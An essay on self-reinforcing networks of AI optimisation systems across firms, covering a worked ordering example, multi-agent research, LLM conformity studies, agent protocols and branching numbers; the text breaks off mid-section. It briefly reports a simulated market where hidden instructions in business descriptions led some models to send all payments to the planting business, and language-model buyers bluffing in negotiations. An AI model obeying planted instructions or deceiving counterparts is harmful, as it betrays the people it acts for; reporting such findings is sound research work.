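# Self-reinforcing networks of AI optimisation systems that no one controls

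## Optimisation systems, suggestions and networks without a controller

An optimisation system is software that repeatedly adjusts decisions to improve a measured objective. Retailers use such systems to set prices and reorder stock, factories to schedule machines, hauliers to plan routes, and software companies to tune code. A single organisation usually owns the system, sets its objective and can switch it off. But when systems with different owners act on one another's output, they can form a network that keeps itself going and that nobody planned or runs, even though each connection may be a sensible arrangement between two organisations.

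An agent is an AI system that can take actions and exchange messages on someone's behalf. Agents count here as one kind of optimisation system, alongside older software that follows fixed formulas. A suggestion is any output of one system that another may adopt, such as an offer, a forecast, a recommended setting or a proposed change. Even a purchase order is a suggestion in this sense, because the system that receives it can act on it or not. A link exists between two systems when one regularly acts on the other's suggestions, so a single accepted offer does not create one.

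A central controller is a person or program that assigns tasks to all members of a network and can stop them all. An emergent network arises from separate links, and nobody designed it as a whole. The owner of each member may still have good control over it.

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on trading algorithms, pricing software, social media bots and other machines that interact with people and with each other. They argue that the collective outcomes cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the humans or the machines alone, and that even simple programs can produce results nobody intended once they are numerous and interdependent. The review covers selected examples, so it cannot show how often this happens, but a small worked case does show how it can.

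### Three firms and a lorry

The following example and its numbers are invented. A retailer runs an ordering system, a manufacturer of bottled water runs a production scheduler, and a haulier runs a route planner. The firms have different owners, and each lets its system act on suggestions from the other two systems, within limits. The ordering system may change an order by up to 25 per cent without asking a person, the scheduler may change the size of a production run by the same proportion, and the route planner may cut its delivery charge to as little as £2.50 a case.

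The three firms linked their systems one pair at a time. The retailer's buyers connected the ordering system to the scheduler to save paperwork. A year later the manufacturer's warehouse manager connected the scheduler to the route planner, and later the haulier's sales staff began sending delivery offers straight to the ordering system. Each pair of firms made its own agreement, and no agreement covers all three.

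In one round of suggestions, the ordering system forecasts that the shops will sell 100 cases next week and sends the scheduler an order for 100. Starting the bottling line costs the manufacturer £240 however long the line runs, so the start-up cost is £2.40 a case for a run of 100 and £2.00 a case for a run of 120. The scheduler's objective is to keep the start-up cost per case low, so it accepts the order but sets the run at 120. It then notifies the route planner that 120 cases will be ready on Monday, 100 of them sold.

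The route planner accepts the notice and reserves a lorry that holds 120 cases. The trip costs the haulier £250 whatever the load. At the ordinary charge of £3.00 a case, a load of 100 brings in £300 and leaves a profit of £50. A full load at £2.60 a case would bring in £312 and leave £62. The planner's objective is profit per trip, so it offers the ordering system the £2.60 rate for taking all 120 cases.

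The ordering system then compares costs. Accepting adds £12 to this week's delivery bill and £8 for a week's storage at 40p a case. It saves £60 next week, when the retailer would have paid £3.00 each to bring in the same 20 cases. The net gain is £40, so the ordering system accepts and raises the order to 120.

The retailer's order has now risen by a fifth, although its customers are buying the same amount of water as before. Every system stayed within its limits, and no person took part. Feedback begins when the larger order goes back to the scheduler and starts the next round.

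All three systems improved the number they measure, but the three firms together can still end up worse off. If the shops sell 100 cases in the second week too, the retailer needs only 80 more, but the bottling line still starts twice and the lorry still runs twice. The haulier collects £552 over the fortnight instead of £600. The retailer is £40 better off, the haulier is £48 worse off, and the manufacturer's start-up costs are unchanged. Together the firms are £8 poorer, which is the cost of storing 20 cases for a week.

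Linking the systems can still be worthwhile. With a lorry big enough for 200 cases, and wider limits, the same kind of offer could replace two production runs and two trips with one of each, saving £490 at a cost of £40 for storage. Firms connect such systems for gains like that. The only problem is that none of the three systems measures the total, so none can tell a good round from a bad one.

### Who designed the whole?

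Three arrangements can produce much the same traffic of orders, notices and offers, and they differ in who stands behind it.

Under central direction, one program controls the others. If a single company owned the shops, the bottling line and the lorries, it could run one planning program over all of them, and that program would add up the costs and find the £8. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo by the computer scientist Randall Davis with Reid Smith, explains that a directing processor has information on what all the others are doing and can match work to capacity in a sensible order. But requests for decisions can arrive faster than that processor can handle them, and if it fails, the whole system fails.

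Under designed decentralisation, no program directs the others while the system runs, but all of them follow rules written by a designer. Each part makes its own decisions from local information, and the designer tries to choose rules under which those decisions add up to something useful. One example is a warehouse whose robots divide the work among themselves. Such a system has no moment-to-moment controller, but its designer can rewrite the rules or turn everything off.

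The three firms fit neither description. Their separately owned systems become linked pair by pair, with nobody designing the whole, and this arrangement produces an emergent network.

Systems engineers have worked with a related idea, the "system of systems", for some decades. Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) proposed a definition and a short taxonomy, which Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* restates as three classes. A directed system has central management that runs it for specific purposes. A collaborative system has a central organisation that cannot compel the members, who cooperate voluntarily towards agreed purposes. A virtual system has neither a central management authority nor centrally agreed purposes. The three firms come closest to the virtual class, although Maier classifies systems by who manages them and what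 they are for, whereas the arrangements above are classified by who designed them.

According to SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, each constituent system has its own local owner, and most systems of systems lack a single responsible authority. But the engineering approach in that entry depends on an agreed common purpose. The retailer, the manufacturer and the haulier have agreed purposes only in pairs, which is weaker than a purpose shared by all three.

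An observer probably cannot tell the arrangements apart by watching them run. Durfee and Rosenschein (1994) met the same difficulty in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* when they tried to separate systems of cooperative programs from systems of self-interested ones. They point out that cooperative programs can also distract or work against each other, so an observer has to look inside the programs or at the design process to classify the system. Someone who saw only the messages between the three firms might well take them for one company's logistics software. Finding out whether anybody has authority over the whole means looking at contracts, permissions and ownership.

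### What multi-agent research supplies

The technical groundwork comes from multi-agent systems research, the branch of computer science that studies groups of interacting autonomous programs. The absence of a controller was part of the definition of these systems from early on. In a 1998 overview of the field, Sycara listed four characteristics: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, there is no global control, data are decentralised, and the agents do not compute in step with one another.

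*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) specified an early general way for programs to offer and accept work, arguably the first to serve as a standard. Smith credited an earlier distributed computing system with a rudimentary version of bidding, in which a bid stated only how much spare memory a machine had.

Under the protocol, a program with a task to hand out announces it with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Idle programs rank the announcements they have received and may bid on one that suits them. The announcing program then ranks the bids and awards the contract. Smith called the program that announces a task its manager and the one that carries it out its contractor, but these are only roles. A contractor can become a manager itself by splitting its task and announcing the pieces. Smith described the resulting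 system as having "neither global control nor global data storage".

Smith tried the protocol in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Each program with plenty of processing power searched for a set of sensors spread well across its area to supply it with data, while each sensor searched for the nearest processor to keep communication short. The protocol let the two sides agree on matches without sharing a standard for judging them. Likewise, the haulier judges its offer to the retailer by profit per trip, while the retailer judges it by stocking costs.

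The design also let a network grow easily, because a new program could join by listening for announcements and bidding, provided that it knew the protocol and the common language. It did not have to tell the others first that it existed. A manager could terminate a contract, and the contractor would then end any subcontracts beneath it, so work could be stopped down each chain of contracts even though no program controlled all of them. The three firms' network is also easy to join, but a cancellation does not necessarily pass down the chain. If the retailer withdraws its order, the scheduler may still fill the bottles for somebody else, and the haulier's planner is under the haulier's control.

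In the 1981 memo on the contract net, Davis and Smith openly assume a system with a single task, whose builders choose every component from scratch and whose parts fully accommodate one another. They contrast this with networks of machines that already have separate jobs, where they say conflicts are sociological and political as well as technical, and designers have to worry about access control and protection. The three firms' situation is very close to this second case, which Davis and Smith set aside.

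Durfee and Rosenschein named the assumptions. Benevolence means that agents help each other whenever they can, as when an eligible program in the contract net submits an honest bid without payment. Common goals means that the agents value the same outcome. The centralised designer assumption, which includes the other two, is that one party built the agents and could calibrate their preferences to suit the whole system.

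In a second line of work, researchers replaced the assumption of benevolence with one from economics and game theory, that each agent tries to maximise its own payoff. They then looked for conditions under which such agents would still tell the truth, share resources or keep agreements. This is much closer to the case of three firms with separate accounts. In many of these studies, though, somebody still sets the incentives or writes the rules for the agents' interactions.

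Some work on haulage in the 1990s came closer still. Sandholm's *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* extended the protocol to agents that each calculate costs by their own criteria, including competing agents. He tested it with real data in a system where dispatch centres of different companies cooperated automatically in vehicle routing. Fischer, Müller and Pischel (1995) also extended the contract net, to model a society of shipping companies that schedule orders cooperatively. Both are exceptions to the picture of one owner with one goal, but their companies took part through a scheme that researchers had designed, which gave them more shared design than the retailer, the manufacturer and the haulier have.

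Research on self-organising systems also drops the assumption that a designer must specify how agents coordinate. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles together, then measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the states of the others. Hierarchies of dependence formed that nobody had programmed. In some runs one agent dominated throughout, while in others the lead passed between agents as the task changed. The starting conditions of the agents' neural networks affected the outcome. The two-dimensional simulation was far simpler than commerce, but it shows that a hierarchy of influence can form without anyone designing it, though the researchers chose the shared objective and trained all three agents on it.

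Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* defines a "collective" as a large system in which every agent optimises its own private measure, while a further measure, the world utility, records how well the whole system is doing. The survey separates two problems. The design problem is to choose private measures or incentives that make the world utility high. The analysis problem is to work out what the parts of an existing system will jointly do. Where nobody has specified a world utility, an analyst can construct one, for instance by summing the agents' own utilities. The £8 loss in the example comes from a small calculation of this kind, which nobody at the three firms had the job of making.

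The newest proposals keep the designer. Song, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Networked AI*, describe varied AI agents that learn continuously from their interactions, with a regulation layer on top to keep the network stable. In their model the next state of agent *i* depends on four things:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *H*ᵢ( *s*ᵢ(*t*), *Z*ᵢ(*t*), *E*(*t*), *u*ᵢ(*t*) )

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's present state, *Z*ᵢ is what reaches it from its neighbours, *E* is the outside environment, *u*ᵢ is a control input from the regulation layer, and *H*ᵢ is the agent's update rule. An emergent network differs in *u*ᵢ. The ordering system, the scheduler and the route planner all receive control inputs, in the form of limits and objectives that their owners set, but these come from three unconnected sources, and no layer above them adjusts all three to keep the whole network stable.

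Sycara had already described open systems of this kind in 1998. Their components are not known in advance, and different people build them at different times with different tools. Her example was the internet, where most agents at the time did little more than retrieve and filter information. The consequences are greater when the agents in such a system place orders and change production runs.

Two questions remain. The first is what leads one system to accept another's suggestion, how separate links join into a network, and why the network persists or breaks down when no one is steering it. The second is who should authorise it. The retailer permitted its ordering system to accept the haulier's offers, and the manufacturer permitted its scheduler to act on the retailer's orders. After one round, the haulier's pricing affects how much water the manufacturer sells, but none of the three firms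 made a decision about that.

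## How one system comes to accept another's suggestion

The haulier's offer changed the retailer's order only because the ordering system accepted it. Acceptance is a step in a program that applies a rule to an input and produces an answer. The input can include the suggestion, the information the receiving system has about its source, and that system's own estimate of the best thing to do. The answer need not be a plain yes or no. The scheduler, for instance, accepted an order for 100 cases and then set the run at 120.

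Acceptance rules differ in which part of the input they weigh most. Classical programs compare the suggestion with their own estimate, and trust models also use the source's record. Many newer agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. These agents tend to go along with others, and because nobody wrote that tendency as a rule, researchers have to measure it by experiment.

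### Comparing a suggestion with the best alternative

A classical program accepts a suggestion if it expects to gain more from it than from its best alternative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bottling line has room for one run on Monday and two customers want it. The retailer's system asks for 100 cases, and a wholesaler has placed a firm order for 90. The £240 start-up cost comes to £2.40 a case on the retailer's order and £2.67 on the wholesaler's. The scheduler accepts the retailer's order because its start-up cost is 27p a case lower.

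Suppose that the retailer sometimes cancels. If the scheduler estimates a 90 per cent chance that the order will go through, expected sales are 90 of the 100 cases, and the two orders tie at £2.67. Below 90 per cent, it should take the wholesaler's order. The suggestion does not include this probability, so the scheduler has to get it from somewhere else.

The rule also depends on what the program counts. The scheduler enlarged its run because it divides the start-up cost by cases bottled. If it divided by cases sold, the 20 extra cases would not lower the cost per case until somebody bought them.

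Timing also affects which order the scheduler accepts. If the retailer's order arrives at nine and the wholesaler's at noon, the scheduler must decide at nine whether to wait for a better one. A rule that compares only the orders already received favours whoever asks first, so a more careful rule also puts a value on waiting.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, wrote down a calculation of this kind for shopping agents in a simulated market at Microsoft. The customer's utility from a purchase is

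*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to have the need met, *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and amenity and 0 if it does not, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items the customer wants. For a meal that costs $11 on average, *V* is $22, so a complete offer at $10 yields $12. An offer at $8 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for yields minus $8, although it is cheaper. The researchers used the formula to score the agents. The agents themselves had a description of the customer's needs, the average price and an instruction to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and they often did something simpler.

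### Weighing the source by its record

A trust model estimates how reliable a source is from its past behaviour towards the system doing the estimating. A reputation model adds reports from others that have dealt with the source. One simple formula needs only a count of promises kept and broken:

trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a source with no record a score of one half and stop a short record from moving the score too far. If the retailer has honoured 44 of its last 48 orders, its score is 45/50, or 0.90, at which the scheduler is indifferent. One more honoured order raises the score to 46/51, just above 0.90, and the scheduler prefers the retailer.

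A new retailer scores 0.50, so the scheduler estimates that only 50 of the 100 cases will sell and gives the Monday run to the wholesaler. The retailer therefore never gets the chance to build a record. Smith's contract net avoided this problem because its designers could assume honest bids. Where firms are separately owned, a newcomer needs another way to build a record, such as small trial orders.

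A seller can also put something at stake. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online market where sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low, and buyers see only the advertised quality and the price before they pay. One version relies on reputation alone, and another adds warranties, which the buyers' instructions describe as a sign that the seller has something at risk. In principle, a warranty can partly make up for a new seller's lack of a track record.

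A good record in one respect may also be weak evidence of reliability in another. The retailer could honour every order and still exaggerate its forecasts, which a count of kept promises would not reveal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a simulated supply chain in which language-model buyers bargained with private information about their own type. Across 2,150 negotiations, the buyers' messages and reasoning were consistent with posing as a different type, though the buyers did not adjust the bluff to their incentives as theory predicts.

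Some rules go by how sure a source claims to be. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had language-model agents judge whether news claims were true, and combined each agent's view with those of its neighbours:

*s* = [ *α p y* + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ ] / [ *α p* + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*ⱼ ]

Here *y* is 0 if the agent thinks the claim is true and 1 if it thinks the claim is false, *p* is its stated confidence, and *α* is the weight on its own view. The sums run over the neighbours *j*. The formula here leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The agent answers "false" if *s* is 0.5 or more.

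Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that a claim is true, and its neighbours are each 60 per cent confident that it is false. With *α* at 0.5, one neighbour brings *s* to 0.40 and the agent keeps its view, but two bring it to 0.57 and the agent switches. With *α* at 0.75, the agent switches only when it has five such neighbours. A system's acceptance threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which it becomes more likely than not to accept, and a designer who uses this formula sets the threshold by choosing *α*. The formula's weakness is that confidence scores are self-reported, so a source that is always sure of itself has more influence than a careful one.

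Listening to others still helped in this experiment. In one arrangement, a central agent received six other agents' judgments on claims that professional fact-checkers had already settled. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the central agent was right 67 per cent of the time when it ignored its own view (*α* = 0), 80 per cent when it gave its own view most of the weight (*α* = 0.75), and 75 per cent when it ignored everyone else. The last two figures are close, given standard errors of up to nine points, but *α* = 0.75 also gave the best results for most of the other models and arrangements.

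### The learned tendency to defer

By default, a language model has no *α* that anyone can look up, so researchers estimate its readiness to defer with variants of an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after his confederates had all given the same wrong answer. The task was easy, but people gave the group's answer on about 32 per cent of these trials.

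*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted the design for twelve openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, school and college science questions, and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh session, along with the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched from its correct answer to its peers' wrong one.

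The models conformed at an average rate of 13.3 per cent, which was raised by one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, at 40.8 per cent. The six models that could solve at least 70 per cent of the questions alone conformed at 10.4 per cent, about a third of the human rate in Asch's experiments. That comparison is loose, since Asch's subjects were judging lines and most of the models' tasks were exam questions.

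Models conformed more on tasks they found hard. This is reasonable if their peers are competent, because a system that is unsure of its own estimate has more to learn from others. It also means that a supplier's forecasting agent would influence a retailer's agent most in unusual weeks, when the retailer's forecast is weakest and nobody knows whether the supplier's is any better.

Models conformed more or less often depending on how their peers were labelled, even though each label was a few words in the prompt that they could not check. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", a wrong majority from Group Blue raised conformity to 16.4 per cent, and one from Group Green lowered it to 4.2 per cent. Conformity was 17.4 per cent when the wrong peers were labelled "AI assistant", but labelling peers as human made no reliable difference. A safety credential had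 a larger effect, with conformity at 19.6 per cent when the wrong majority held one and 6.2 per cent when it did not. These models gave a source more weight because of a claim about it, whereas a trust model does so after good results.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved the average rate to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the effect of group labels. But reasoning is slower and costs more, so a firm that processes thousands of small offers a day may well switch it off.

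Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six leading models of autumn 2026, among them GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model one hundred times to fill the blank in a sentence, to measure how often it chose each word on its own. They then offered it a choice of four words, sometimes telling it that one or more other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

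When the suggested word was one the model sometimes gave unprompted, one peer raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten peers raised it by 49. When the model had never produced the word but its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, ten peers raised its share by 30 points. When the meaning was far from the favourite's, ten peers had no effect. The effect differed considerably between models. For words they already used, ten peers raised the share by 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 and by 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

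The distance between a suggestion and the system's own estimate seems to matter at least as much as the number of peers behind it. If a system plans to order 100 cases, a suggestion of 120 is close to its estimate and a suggestion of 400 is far from it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou think that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model to accept a change it would refuse to make all at once, though they did not test this. Their evidence also comes from ten sentences with one blank each, a very different task from purchasing.

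Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people follow others because the others may know better, from normative conformity, where they follow to fit in. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on a question with no right answer, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit and stated that other participants preferred the other. The researchers varied one sentence about the circumstances.

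Four of the six models followed their peers more when the ballot was named than when it was secret, and five followed them more when the vote would count in a performance review. Five also followed their peers more when the peers had seen the room and noted its lighting, which is a reason to listen to them. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Four models conformed more when the prompt described the peers as regular colleagues with whom they would keep working. One of the two exceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, already followed its peers every time on a named ballot, so its rate could not increase.

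That result matters for networks because a link is by definition a continuing relation. If it carried over to business, linking two agents could by itself make each more willing to accept the other's proposals, before either has shown that its proposals are any good. The evidence is still weak, since a vote about fruit is a poor stand-in for a supply contract and the models tested are at least a generation old.

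### Where the findings disagree

Conformity rates vary widely between studies. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models went along with a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time, against 13.3 per cent in the study by Soffer and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Soffer and colleagues counted only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so conforming meant giving up a right answer, whereas a norm about how to behave often has no right answer.

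The two studies also differ on whether the source matters, and this difference is harder to reconcile. In the study of norms, saying that a few people had casually mentioned the norm worked about as well as an order from senior management. In the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, one phrase about a credential roughly tripled the conformity rate.

It is also unclear whether better models defer less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Weng and colleagues in which larger models were more independent. The study of norms found no link between capability and conformity. Soffer and colleagues found that size and ability significantly predicted conformity across the twelve models only when the models reasoned before answering. The shifts of 22 to 49 points in the autumn 2026 models suggest that newer models still defer, at least when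 they have no strong view.

A model can have a low conformity rate and still judge advice badly. Soffer and colleagues gave their models only wrong majorities, so a model that ignored everybody would have scored perfectly. In use, a scheduler can lose money by ignoring an accurate warning of falling demand as well as by believing a false one. The cascades paper cites a study in which wrong peers did more harm than correct peers did good, and another, of 23 models, in which most attempts to make models resist bad advice also made them less receptive to good advice.

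The twelve models kept most of their correct answers, and the newer six refused distant suggestions altogether. *The Invisible Handshake*, a 2026 opinion piece from United Nations University, is therefore too strong as a general claim when it argues that a model builds on another model's output without scrutinising it. The argument fits better where a suggestion is plausible and the receiver has no firm estimate of its own, which is common in business.

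As a remedy, Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists conformity bias among six main ways in which groups of agents fail, but it is written for a single organisation that controls every agent involved. The retailer cannot change how the haulier's planner works, but it can make its own system record a forecast before opening the haulier's offer, without anyone else's consent.

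### Taking the first offer

Microsoft's simulated marketplace tested acceptance in a setting closer to trade. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the agents used 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence supports the finding about first offers. Across the models, the first proposal to arrive won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and the third almost never won in most conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of a fast reply over a better one at 10 to 30 times. That range is a little high for the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

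These rates alone do not prove that customers lost out, because taking the first acceptable offer is sensible when the offers are alike or delay is harmful. Other results in the simulation suggest that customers did lose out. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers guess that agents with more businesses to choose from contact more unsuitable ones, receive poor proposals early and accept one. When the agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

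Fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in the businesses' descriptions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all the payments to the business that planted them.

Later work treats the order of offers as an unresolved problem. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book on a customer's behalf, requires a model to pass a check for the first-proposal effect before its choices count as preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of shopping agents, reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first. In the Microsoft study, the leading models showed no such bias towards the top of a list of search results, only towards the first proposal to arrive, so the audit and the Microsoft study disagree about when order matters.

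### Standing approval

In many organisations a person at first approves each suggestion. After a few dozen sensible ones, the person switches on a setting that gives standing approval to the whole class, and the system then accepts such suggestions without asking. The retailer's limit of 25 per cent on order changes is an example. Somebody once decided that changes up to that size were harmless, and nobody has looked at an individual change since.

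Google Ads recommends changes to an advertiser's account, such as new keywords or a different way of bidding, and the advertiser can choose types of recommendation for Google to apply automatically. Similarly, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot propose updates to the outside code a program relies on, and a software team can set its project to merge these proposals once automated tests pass. Some teams allow this only for releases whose version number marks them as minor.

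In both cases, the party that makes the suggestions also helps decide what the approved class includes. Google defines the types of recommendation, and the publisher of an update chooses its version number. The advertiser or software team has therefore approved a category whose contents someone else can change later.

Walmart has used software from Pactum to negotiate terms with some of its suppliers by chat. The retailer sets the range of acceptable terms beforehand, and the software can agree to anything within it. People at the suppliers typed the replies, so only Walmart had delegated acceptance to software. Whether such an agreement legally binds the firm is a question of authority, separate from the acceptance rule.

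A language model's readiness to defer adds to the effect of standing approval. If the retailer replaced its ordering system with an agent that nearly always takes the first offer, the 25 per cent limit would be the only check on the haulier's proposals. Because the limit applies only to each change, three accepted increases of 25 per cent could take an order from 100 cases to 195 within the setting the buyer approved. A cap on the total change over a month would prevent this, but only if the buyer thought of it when switching the setting on.

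## How separate links grow into a network

A system can accept only the suggestions that reach it. In the example, staff at the firms set up each link. These links accumulate slowly because each one takes work at both firms. Several groups have now published standards that would let a system find another firm's system, read what it offers and send it a request with little or no help from staff.

### Finding another firm's system

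Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents communicate even if they have different makers and owners. An organisation that uses it publishes an agent card, a short machine-readable file, at a standard place on its website. The card gives the agent's name, a plain-language description, its skills and the address for requests.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an agent chooses and uses a provider. A person gives the agent a task and the addresses of some possible providers. The agent fetches their cards, and its language model reads the text and decides whether to use a provider. The provider's agent then does the work and returns the result. With this protocol, the retailer's agent could compare the cards of five hauliers it had never dealt with and send one of them a job, without a person reading the cards.

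A2A does not include a way to search for agents. Their addresses have to come from a directory, a person who enters them, or a check of whether a known website has an agent card in the standard place. The protocol makes authentication optional, and the descriptions on the cards are the providers' own claims.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, such as a stock database. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, for internal tools, and A2A as the horizontal layer, for agents that work together as peers. The division is looser in practice. Anyone can put an MCP server on the open internet, so either protocol can link one firm to another.

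Directories let agents search for one another. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a private directory on Amazon's cloud where an agent searches for "compliance check employment law", receives a list of matching agents and calls them through MCP. The directory leaves out draft and retired agents, so whoever runs it decides which agents others can find.

The NANDA project (Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture), which Ramesh Raskar leads at the MIT Media Lab, aims to join such directories together. As the head of the Czech firm Retailys described the plan on the technology site Lupa.cz, each company would keep its own directory and choose which details to show outsiders, and a shared index would point to all the directories. Every agent would have a record of its capabilities, contact points and credentials that others could verify. The project is at the first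 of three planned stages and is not an accepted standard. The head of Retailys also warns that power could again concentrate in whoever runs the dominant directories, even if the records are spread out.

### How far these tools are in use

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of organisations supporting A2A rose from just over 50 to more than 150 in a year, and that A2A is in production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The Linux Foundation hosts the project, and an organisation can support a standard without running agents on it.

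An independent count by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues is far smaller. They looked for an agent card on 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. This is a lower bound, because a search of public websites would miss agents that firms list only in private directories.

MCP is much more common. The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* reports more than 110 million downloads a month in May 2026, but the article is promotional, and one team can download the same software many times. According to *Ads for Agents* (2026), the two largest directories list 21,587 and 19,479 servers.

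Many listed servers do not work, and a server that disappears within days cannot form a lasting link with another system. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 76 of 179 listed servers responded to connection attempts. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 21,000 MCP endpoints on the open internet in May 2026, but 193 of the 464 servers that responded in one round of its own tests were unreachable about three days later.

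Some production use of A2A stays within one company. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, made three parts of its assistant available through A2A. Eon owns all three and can switch them off. In late 2026, an agent can find and use a stranger's system, but people probably still start most links between firms.

Links that people make can still add up to a network nobody planned. Suppose the haulier also starts sending offers to a bakery's ordering system, which already has links with a flour mill and a van firm. That one agreement joins two groups of three systems into a group of six, and the bottled-water manufacturer may never have heard of the mill. Around 1960, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that when links join many members at random, groups stay small until the average member has more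 than one link, after which a single group includes a sizeable share of all the members. Firms do not choose partners at random, so the exact threshold does not carry over, but a modest rise in the number of links can connect a great many systems.

### The branching number

A connection between two distant systems does not mean that a suggestion will travel from one to the other, because every system on the way has to accept something. The branching number *R* is the average number of further acceptances that one accepted suggestion causes:

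*R* = *m* × *p*

Here *m* is the number of onward suggestions that follow each acceptance, and *p* is the probability that the receiver accepts each one.

Suppose each acceptance leads to four onward suggestions and receivers accept 20 per cent of them, so *R* is 0.8. The first acceptance causes 0.8 others on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. The average total, counting the first, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Most chains are shorter, because a few long ones pull up the average. The chance that all four receivers decline at the first step is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

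If receivers accept 30 per cent, *R* is 1.2, and each round is larger than the last on average. The spread can still die out through early bad luck. Call the probability of this *q*. An onward suggestion leads nowhere if the receiver declines it, which has probability 0.7, or if the receiver accepts it but the chain that follows dies out, which has probability 0.3*q*. The whole spread dies out only if all four suggestions lead nowhere:

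*q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴

The smallest solution is about 0.60, so there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the spread does not die out.

The same rise in *R* could come from more connections instead of receivers that accept more often. Six onward suggestions with a 20 per cent chance each also give 1.2. A purchasing manager who slightly loosens a limit raises *p*, and a directory that finds two more partners for each system raises *m*. Both changes can look like small improvements to the firms involved, and no firm can calculate *R* without knowing how the other firms' systems behave.

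The formula assumes that *m* and *p* are the same for every system and that each decision is independent of the others, which is not true of real networks. If one system in ten sends 40 onward suggestions and the other nine send none, the average is still four and *R* is still 1.2, but the chance of lasting spread falls from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent. In networks with two-way links, though, well-connected systems also receive more suggestions, so a chain is more likely to reach one.

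The formula also assumes that every suggestion goes to a system that has not yet accepted it. This is reasonable early in the spread through a large network, but wrong for the three firms, where the suggestion soon comes back to the system that started it. In any finite network, a spread that does not die out early stops growing when no new systems are left.

Finally, *p* stays the same however many others have accepted. This assumption fits the haulier's offer, because the ordering system compares costs regardless of who else has taken the discount. It fits an uncertain forecast less well, because language models often give more weight to an answer when more of their peers support it.

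### When one contact is not enough

Sociologists distinguish simple contagion, which needs only one contact to spread, from complex contagion, which needs reinforcement from several. In 2002, the sociologist Duncan Watts analysed a version of complex contagion in which each member of a network accepts what is spreading once the share of its contacts that have accepted it reaches a threshold.

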